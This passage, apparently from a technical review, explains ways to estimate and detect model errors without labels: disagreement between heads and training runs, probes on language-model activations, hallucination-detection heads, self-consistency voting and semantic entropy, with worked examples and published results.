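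- If the errors never coincide, consistency is only 60%, but disagreement catches every error.

Disagreement is therefore least useful for finding errors in the most consistent of these models. If a model is always right on one task, however, its consistency equals its accuracy on the other.

The next table gives results for the largest versions of the four models tested, using the most plausible altered detail for each example. The last three columns compare the caption with each of the other tasks.

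| Model | Accuracy on questions | Caption and answer consistent | Caption and location consistent | Caption and generated image consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-IO | 92.3% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 50.8% |
| OFA | 82.7% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| Kosmos-2 | 44.8% | 70.9% | 70.1% | – |
| GILL | 35.7% | 51.9% | – | 57.6% |

Unified-IO was the most accurate at answering questions but less consistent than OFA. Maharana and colleagues infer that when Unified-IO makes a mistake in one task, it rarely makes the same mistake in another. This helps an error indicator, because a mistake that appears in only one task produces a conflict, although they treat it as a defect. However, Unified-IO's caption and answer conflicted in 31.3% of the tests, while it answered only 7.7% of the questions wrongly. The first figure comes from a choice between two versions and the second from free answers, but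 they suggest that most conflicts would be false alarms.

The figures near 50% for image generation contain little information. If a model chooses at random between the original and the altered version in one task, its consistency with any other task is 50%, however well it does the other task. The probabilities Unified-IO gave to images with the right caption overlapped almost completely with those it gave with an altered caption, so its choices may have been close to random.

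Training a model to be consistent can also weaken the check, because its outputs can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Maharana and colleagues gave OFA extra training to make its rankings of possible answers more similar across tasks. Compared with the same amount of ordinary extra training, this raised consistency between captions and answers from 81.1% to 83.8%, while accuracy on questions went from 82.7% to 82.4%. The loss that Zamir and colleagues used carries less of this risk, because it pulls each prediction towards a right answer.

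### Estimating error rates from agreement

An engineer can use the outputs' agreement rate and accuracy to calculate how often their errors coincide. Conversely, by assuming how often errors coincide, the engineer can estimate accuracy from the agreement rate without any labels.

Two yes/no classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of inputs on which both are wrong, the agreement rate is

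a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), show that three classifiers are enough to find every error rate if their errors are independent. In that case e₁₂ = e₁ × e₂, and the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three classifiers form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates. Combining them gives

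(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of inputs. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and the first classifier is wrong 10% of the time. The same steps give 20% and 30% for the others. The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean an error rate of 90%. The agreement rates alone can't rule this out, so the method has to assume the classifiers do better than chance.

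Independent errors are a poor assumption for heads that share a backbone. Suppose three heads are each wrong on 20% of inputs, and each pair is wrong together on 12% instead of the 4% expected under independence. Each pair then agrees 84% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 8.8% for each head, less than half the true 20%.

When classifiers have dependent errors, there are always more unknowns than equations, so Platanios, Blum and Mitchell choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the observed agreement allows. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth on two real datasets, one of them from NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a system that sorts phrases into categories such as cities and fruit. NELL's classifiers used different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city) or the words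 around it (such as "mayor of"). Heads that use the same features don't have this difference in evidence, so the most independent solution is more likely to be wrong for them.

Logical rules between tasks can supply some of the missing information. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used the facts that nothing is both a city and an animal, and that every cat is an animal. When predictions break a rule, at least one of them is wrong. The rules can also help exclude the solution in which every classifier is worse than chance, because reversing all the answers would put most phrases into several categories that can't overlap.

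They tested this on 553,940 phrases with six classifiers. The older agreement method's six estimated error rates were off by a total of 0.260 with seven categories and 0.350 with eleven, or about four and six percentage points per classifier. Treating the majority answer as correct gave slightly smaller totals, 0.238 and 0.303. The method with logical rules was off by a total of 0.152 and 0.180, about three points per classifier in both cases.

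### Two training runs of the same network

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler way to estimate error. The researchers trained the same network twice on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the photographs. The two networks disagreed on new photographs about as often as each one was wrong. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, networks with different starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of photographs and disagreed on 30.7%.

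This is surprising because two networks with the same error rate could disagree on any share of the photographs from zero, if they made identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never got the same photograph wrong. With only two classes, the disagreement rate equals the error rate exactly when half of each network's mistakes are on photographs the other also gets wrong.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds on average if the ensemble, meaning the collection of networks that such training could produce, is calibrated. Consider all the photographs that 80% of the networks label "cat" and 20% label "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these photographs really are cats. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on

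0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of them. A single network is wrong when it answers "dog" for a cat or "cat" for a dog, which is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The true label behaves like the vote of one more network. The same reasoning applies to every other split of the votes, so it applies to the whole set of photographs.

If the ensemble isn't perfectly calibrated, its disagreement and error differ by at most its calibration error, summed over all classes. In the CIFAR-10 test with different starting weights, the difference was 3.0 points and the limit was 9.8 points, more than three times as large.

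Engineers can't easily tell whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and an engineer with labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume when the new data resemble the training data.

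Kirsch and Gal tested this by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included photographs with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10's own test set, and it was worse overall on a related collection that mixes in photographs from another source. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an engineer most needs it. But error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found seems more robust than their explanation for it.

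Disagreement does not always match error. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks already trained on a large photograph collection, disagreement approximately matched error in all but three of the twelve combinations: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Without labels, a user could not have identified these exceptions from the disagreement rate alone.

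The theorem also covers a single network that outputs probabilities. If a network gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, two answers drawn from those probabilities disagree 32% of the time, just as two members of the ensemble do. (Comparing several answers sampled from one language model uses a similar idea.) Disagreement between training runs is therefore closely related to confidence, and an engineer should check that it gives a better estimate than confidence does before training and running a second network.

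Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for agreement to match accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four inputs. The main classifier is right on the first and fourth, and a second classifier is right on the first and third. They agree on the first, where both are right, and on the second, where both are wrong. Agreement is 50%, the same as the main classifier's accuracy, even though the second classifier is badly calibrated.

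In the same example, disagreement is useless for finding the main classifier's mistakes. It flags the third input, where the main classifier is wrong, and the fourth, where it is right, but misses the error on the second, so the AUROC is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues' result has a milder version of this limitation. Networks disagree more often than they are wrong on many photographs and less often on many others, and these differences cancel only when added up over all the photographs.

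Jiang and colleagues compared complete networks, each with its own backbone. Two heads that share a backbone would probably disagree too little, as the heads in Singh's robot simulator did. An engineer would therefore first have to fit a conversion from disagreement to error, as with rotation accuracy.

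## Reading a language model's errors from its internal activations

Comparing outputs requires at least two, but someone who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened usually gets a single answer in fluent prose. If the model hasn't learned the date, it may guess, and the reader can't tell from the wording that a guess is wrong.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often this happens. Its test began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its hallucination rate is

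wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October's rates as 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

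The rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 11%, so it gave wrong answers to about 5 in 100 questions (11% of the other 42%). Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48, which works out to about 65% right and 17% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in five of the answers Claude Opus 5.5 gave was wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon.

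A model could reduce its error rate to zero by refusing every question. An error indicator that flagged only the 17 wrong answers and left the 65 right ones alone would be more useful. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) started the search for such an indicator inside the model. They added a head that predicts from the question alone the probability that the model will answer it correctly. Later heads also read the answer.

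### How to build one

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on such activations while the model itself stays unchanged. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect answers that the model wrote and label each as right or wrong. If the answers are long, split them into single claims and label those.
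2. Choose a token position and a layer. For a short answer, the last token is a natural choice, because by then the model has processed the whole answer. For a claim, an engineer can average over its tokens.
3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the activations.
4. Test it on new answers against scores computed from the model's token probabilities.

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

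p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced one of the first methods for reading a language model's errors from its internal activations. The method uses a small network instead of a linear probe.

The mistakes in step 1 should be the model's own, even though it's easier to write false sentences and feed them to the model. Invented mistakes differ from those a model makes unprompted, and the probe may learn to detect that difference.

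Token probabilities are the baseline in step 4 because the model already computes them, just as a photograph classifier already computes its top probability, but they are harder to interpret for text. A model might consistently give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, yet split its probability between "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932". This lowers the probability of the first token even though the date is not in doubt. A trained head can learn which kinds of uncertainty indicate an error.

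### Uncertainty heads on a frozen model

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained heads that judge individual claims. Their main experiments used the open models Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Each model wrote 3,300 biographies for the training data, all of fairly famous people, so that it would have some information about them but not all. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or too general to check. This produced 57,671 claims from Mistral and 83,716 from Gemma. Labelling one model's biographies cost about $100.

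The auxiliary head's main input is the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each layer has several internal components called attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight. For both models, Shelmanov and colleagues got the best results from the weights on only the two preceding tokens. In a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, that is still 2,048 weights per token. They also gave the auxiliary head the logarithms of the highest token probabilities at each step.

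The head, a small network, then shortens each token's list of numbers, marks the tokens that belong to the claim, and passes the whole sequence through one or two transformer layers, the type used in language models. It averages the results over the claim's tokens and estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. The head has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the running time, not counting the time to split the text into claims.

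The table gives results for Mistral, with a head trained only on biographies. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are nearly the same as the average precision reported for ConfidNet. Ranking claims at random would give an area roughly equal to the share of claims that are unsupported. "Claim probability" uses the token probabilities alone. "Adjusted probability" also uses a second model to discount uncertainty over wording. "Hidden-state network" is Azaria and Mitchell's method.

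| Subject of the text | Random score | Claim probability | Adjusted probability | Hidden-state network | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
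| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The uncertainty head did best on every subject except landmarks, and its lead over the token probabilities was much larger than ConfidNet's over a classifier's top probability. Its score fell from 0.66 on biographies to 0.34 on landmarks, partly because Mistral made fewer unsupported claims about landmarks, which lowers any method's score. A user would still notice the difference, because about two in three of the head's alarms about landmarks would be false, averaged over thresholds.

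The seven other subjects are new to the head but not very different from biographies, because every prompt asks for an encyclopedia-style account of something famous. Adding training data from all the other subjects raised the scores by at most 0.02, which suggests that the head learned little from them that it hadn't already learned from biographies. The head may do worse on legal advice or computer code.

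Shelmanov and colleagues trained a head for Gemma on English biographies and tested it on biographies in three other languages. It scored 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.46 in English. The best methods that needed no training scored 0.49 in Russian, 0.44 in Chinese and 0.31 in German. The attention pattern that accompanies an invented fact therefore seems to depend little on the language.

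Adding hidden states to a head that used attention and token probabilities lowered its score on validation biographies from 0.642 to 0.589, even though a head can in principle ignore an input that doesn't help. Heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those with attention alone sometimes showed no overfitting after ten. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject of a text, so a head can memorise which people the model got wrong instead of learning the general signs of a mistake.

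GPT-4o labelled both the training and test claims. If it regularly marks some true but obscure claims as unsupported, a head that learns to copy this mistake will score better. This could explain some of the head's advantage over token probabilities, which aren't trained on GPT-4o's labels.

### A detection head that changes the model

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) let the head's training change the language model. Their task was narrower. The model receives a question and passages retrieved from a document collection, and should answer from those passages alone. A hallucination is anything in the answer that the passages don't support, so the checker needs only the passages.

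The researchers built their training and test data from Wikipedia facts whose references were dated after 23 May 2024, too late for the four Llama and Mistral models in the study to have learned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the facts into 4,623 questions. For half of these, the researchers left out the passage containing the answer, so the models should have declined to answer. The models gave 18,492 responses in total, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens in them. One person checked 100 responses and mostly agreed with Gemini about which contained a hallucination.

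The detection head is a three-layer network attached to the middle layer of the language model. It takes each token's hidden state and outputs a probability p̂ that the token is hallucinated. Training minimises a joint loss over the tokens x of the response:

L = −Σ log P(x_t | earlier tokens) + λ Σ BCE(p̂_t, y_t)

The first sum is the usual loss for predicting text. In the second, y is 1 for a hallucinated token and 0 otherwise. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p̂ when y is 1 and −log(1 − p̂) when y is 0. The weight λ was 1.

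Training keeps the model's original weights fixed and adjusts LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to every layer. The detection loss updates the adapters below the middle layer, so it can change the hidden states that the head takes as input. This made hallucinated tokens easier to separate from the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the AUROC at the middle layer rose from 0.789 to 0.896.

Joint training also changed what the models wrote. The table compares each model before and after this training. For Llama 2, it also includes a version trained on reference answers without a detection head.

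| | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, joint training | Llama 2, text only | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated when the passages held the answer | 43.0% | 15.5% | 60.9% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Hallucinated when they didn't | 70.9% | 11.1% | 26.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Declined to answer (ideally 50%) | 23.0% | 45.2% | 66.6% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Malformed responses | 0.07% | 1.59% | 0.14% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

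Llama 2's overall hallucination rate fell from 57% to 13%. The newer Qwen3-4B had much less room to improve, and its rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%. Ridder and colleagues describe the text quality as still high, which is fair, but Llama 2 produced malformed responses more than twenty times as often as before.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the detection head. The joint loss requires responses with marked hallucinations, while the text-only version was trained on reference answers, so the two seem to differ in training text as well as in the head. A cleaner test would train on the same responses with λ set to 0.

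The jointly trained Qwen3-4B detected unsupported tokens with an AUROC of 0.933 on the study's own test set, compared with 0.584 for perplexity and 0.778 for Lookback Lens. Lookback Lens is a linear classifier that leaves the model frozen and compares its attention to the prompt with its attention to its own earlier output. When whole responses were scored by their most suspicious token, joint training reached 0.949 and Lookback Lens 0.944. Changing the model therefore helped to locate unsupported words but did little to identify the responses that contained them.

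The test responses came from the Llama and Mistral models, so Qwen3-4B's head was checking other models' text against the passages. The AUROC of 0.933 therefore doesn't show how well the head would catch the mistakes Qwen3-4B still makes in its own answers after the training. Those mistakes could be harder to detect, since training has already removed some of the model's other mistakes.

The signal was much weaker without passages. On questions about popular Wikipedia topics, the AUROC for whole responses was 0.961 when the prompt included a passage that agreed with what the model had learned in training. Without a passage, it was 0.693, compared with 0.618 for perplexity. Results for catching wrong answers from memory, as in the Artificial Analysis test, will probably be closer to 0.69 than to 0.96.

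### Freezing the model or training it

The two designs have no shared test, so we can't tell from their results which one detects more errors. Shelmanov and colleagues scored claims that a model made from memory, using the area under the precision-recall curve, while Ridder and colleagues mostly scored tokens against passages, using the AUROC.

When adding an error-predicting head to a finished language model, freezing the model is the better default, as it is for a finished photograph classifier. Joint training changes the model, so engineers have to test it again, including on unrelated tasks, which Ridder and colleagues didn't test.

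Joint training makes more sense for a company that already plans to fine-tune a model to answer questions from its own documents, because the company would benefit from fewer hallucinations even if the detector were no better. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) also train adapters along with a probe, but as a compromise they try to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. Ridder and colleagues found that this method beat their own on two of four datasets of whole responses, though it ran on a larger model.

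### Correctness or the model's own judgement

Training a head on labels for right and wrong answers doesn't guarantee that it learns to detect correctness, because it can use anything that correlates with the labels. For example, when asked whether its own answer is correct, a language model tends to reply "yes" for right answers and "no" for wrong ones. A head could learn to predict this reply instead and still do well on most tests.

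Suppose that a model writes 100 answers, with these results:

| | Model judges the answer correct | Model judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 60 | 5 |
| **Wrong answer** | 10 | 25 |

A head that perfectly predicts the model's self-judgement and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.82. But it would miss all ten wrong answers that the model judges correct, which a user could not have found by asking the model.

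Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built a test from right answers the model judged wrong and wrong answers it judged right. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from a model, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and chose one of each at random. Lu then asked the model about each answer, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. The hidden states came from the last token of each answer, before the model was asked whether it was correct.

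Lu did this with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on questions about film actors. Each combination of model and subject left 362 to 2,775 questions, with 249 to 2,146 answers where the model misjudged whether it was correct.

Lu built one simple probe by subtracting the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones, without using the self-judgements. Answers whose hidden states lie further along the resulting direction should be more likely to be right. Lu then applied the direction from one subject to the conflicting answers in the other. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, and the probability of this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. As an error indicator for those answers, the probe would have had an AUROC between 0.126 and 0.433,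 which is worse than guessing.

To separate the two influences, let A be the average hidden state of right answers that the model endorsed, B of right answers it rejected, C of wrong answers it endorsed, and D of wrong answers it rejected. Lu defined one direction for self-judgement and one for correctness:

u = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

w = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

Each direction averages the effect of one variable while holding the other constant. The next table shows how well each direction ranked the conflicting answers by its variable in a new subject.

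| Model | Direction from | Tested on | Self-judgement, AUROC | Correctness, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | Mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 |
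| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction worked in every row, while the correctness direction worked in none. The change of subject can't fully explain this difference. When Lu tested the directions on new questions from the same subject, the self-judgement direction still scored above chance in all eight cases (0.649 to 0.915), but the correctness direction did so only for Llama on mathematics.

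Scores below chance might seem to mean that the hidden states contain no usable information about correctness, but that doesn't follow. From the definitions, B − C = w − u, so the average difference between the scores that the correctness direction gives to the two conflicting groups is

w·(B − C) = w·w − w·u

This is negative whenever the overlap between the two directions, w·u, is larger than w·w. Suppose that a hidden state has just two numbers, and that being right adds 1 to both while being endorsed adds 4 to the first. If answers that are wrong and rejected have the state (0, 0), then those that are wrong and endorsed have (4, 0), and those that are right and rejected have (1, 1). The correctness direction is (1, 1), so projecting onto it adds the two numbers, which gives 4 for the wrong, endorsed answers and 2 for the right, rejected ones. The second number alone would separate right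 from wrong perfectly, since it is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one.

A probe that ignored the first number would solve the problem in this example. Lu tested only directions between averages, and points out that a nonlinear probe, or one fitted to the task, might do better. The experiment shows that an ordinary probe can follow self-judgement. It doesn't show that every probe must, or that the attention-based heads of Shelmanov and colleagues do. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their heads can't help when a model is confident in false information it learned in training.

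Lu also ruled out several simpler explanations. To check whether the self-judgement direction was tracking an answer's probability or length, Lu removed the parts of the scores that those two quantities could predict. Self-judgement still beat correctness in all eight tests, by 0.180 to 0.751. Computing the directions from differences between two answers to the same question gave similar results, so question difficulty can't account for the gap. Neither random directions nor directions computed from shuffled labels reproduced the gap.

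The pattern also held on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For these tests, Lu inserted each answer letter as if the model had chosen it. In all 16 combinations of model, source subject and test, self-judgement scored above chance and correctness scored below it. When Lu adjusted for the model's preference for particular letters, the gap disappeared in one combination, OLMo with a direction from films tested on TruthfulQA.

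Lu selected the conflicts deliberately, so their share of the sample doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. If they are rare, a probe that follows the model's judgement of its own answer will still catch most errors. But an engineer could then get much the same result by asking the model whether its answer is correct, which requires no labelled data or access to activations. The model's reply to that question should therefore be included as a baseline, alongside the token probabilities.

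Testing the probe separately on endorsed and rejected answers is even more informative. In the two-number example, the correctness direction gives a score of 6 to endorsed answers that are right and 4 to endorsed answers that are wrong, so it ranks them correctly even though it fails on the conflicts. Such a probe could still find mistakes among endorsed answers if the engineer set a different alarm threshold for each group.

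### Predicting success from the question alone

The head that Kadavath and colleagues added has an advantage over all of these probes, because its prediction is ready before the model writes anything. A system could use it to decide whether to look up a fact or send the question to a stronger model, without first generating a bad answer.

Such a head gives the same score to every answer to a question, so it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. On Lu's pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. It can learn how hard the question is for the model, or whether the question has an answer. Shelmanov and colleagues note that Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on hidden states to predict whether a question has an answer.

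A probe can score well at predicting errors from question difficulty alone. Suppose that half of the questions in a test are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 30% right. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.81 for finding wrong answers. A probe that reads the finished answer could reach 0.81 in the same way. To check whether the probe has learned anything about the answer, an engineer can compare it with a question-only probe, or test it on right and wrong answers to the same question, as Lu did.

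Hidden states may contain more information once the model has written its answer. Lu cites *How Do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which found information about confidence around the end of an answer that went beyond the answer's token probabilities. This leaves open whether the extra information concerns correctness or only the model's judgement of its own answer.

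If a question is hard for every model, a probe on one model's activations could predict a second model's mistakes about as well as the first's. Questions on which the models disagree are therefore a better test of whether a model's activations hold information about its correctness that other models' activations lack. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used such questions and, by Lu's account, found this private information in only some subjects. In the others, an engineer who can't read a closed model's activations may lose little by putting a question-only probe on an open model.

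## Checking a language model's answers against each other

An engineer who can't read a closed model's activations can still send it the same question ten times. Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the ten answers can differ. If they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

Comparing sampled answers is a form of disagreement detection in which the outputs come from the same backbone, head and question, and differ only in the random choices made during sampling. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but a model gives "1923" a probability of 0.9. About nine in ten samples will contain the wrong year. Drawing more samples would estimate that 0.9 more precisely but add no evidence about when the bridge opened. Sampled answers can therefore share even more of their errors than the coupled heads in the earlier worked table.

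### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning before each answer, sampled 40 solutions per problem, and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. One problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, gave 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25 miles, by different reasoning.

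Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer also correlated strongly with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

For these problems, agreement between answers helped indicate which were correct in a way that the probability of a written solution did not. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the solution's average token probability, accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with equal votes, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. They argue that voting works because many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to end at the same wrong number. The solutions therefore have to vary in their reasoning. With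 a smaller model, LaMDA, voting on the greedy answers from 40 random orderings of the prompt's examples raised accuracy only from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting on 40 sampled solutions raised it to 27.7%.

Voting also changes which errors remain. Showing users the winning answer corrects many of the mistakes that other samples contradict. Every remaining mistake is a wrong answer that won the vote, and if it won by a large majority, the level of agreement doesn't indicate an error.

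### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can count votes for a number, but "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group, using a second language model to judge whether each of the two implies the other. If both implications hold, the answer joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts a new one.
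3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute their entropy.

The result is the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c. If the model's owner doesn't reveal token probabilities, P(c) can be the share of answers with that meaning. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version worked about as well.

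Suppose that six of ten answers date the bridge to 1932, three to 1923 and one to 1930, all in different words. The semantic entropy, using natural logarithms, is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they had ten different ones. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would give 2.30 even if every answer contained the right year. Entropy also depends on how the answers outside the largest group are divided, which does not affect the winner's share of a vote. If those four answers gave four different years, the largest group would still have 60% of the votes, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

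The grouping can be too strict. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions. Its AUROC for finding wrong answers averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a linear probe trained on the final hidden state.

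Checking a paragraph takes extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

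Sampling this many answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics and needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, but it still needs several answers to each question.

### Predicting disagreement from one answer

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state, which avoids sampling at run time. For each training question, they saved the hidden state from one greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low groups at the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible, and trained the probe to tell the groups apart. Training doesn't require known correct answers, so any collection of questions can be used.

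The probe could detect high entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. It worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the high scores may reflect the type of question. One biomedical set included many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well there just by detecting such questions. In a more convincing second experiment, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

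On tasks the probes had trained on, the entropy probe detected errors about as well as a correctness probe, which is trained on right and wrong answers. Average AUROC differences were between −0.020 and +0.028 across models. On new tasks, the entropy probe's AUROC was higher by 0.022 to 0.105. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is good at, knowledge that wouldn't carry over to new subjects. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either probe.

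An entropy probe also misses errors that its training target, semantic entropy, misses. If a model nearly always dates the bridge to 1923 when the correct year is 1932, the semantic entropy is low, and the probe is trained to rate such questions as low-risk. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) instead uses the probability that the model will answer the question wrongly as the target. If the model answers 1923 with probability 0.9 and 1932 with probability 0.1, the entropy is only 0.33, but the new target is 0.9. Training with this target requires the correct answers.

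For short factual answers, an engineer may need neither a probe nor repeated sampling. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured how undecided a model was at the first meaningful token of one greedy answer. They took the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and computed

φ = 1 − H / log 100

where H is the entropy of those probabilities. If one token has all the probability, φ is 1. If two tokens have half each, φ is 0.85, so the score shouldn't be read as a probability of being right.

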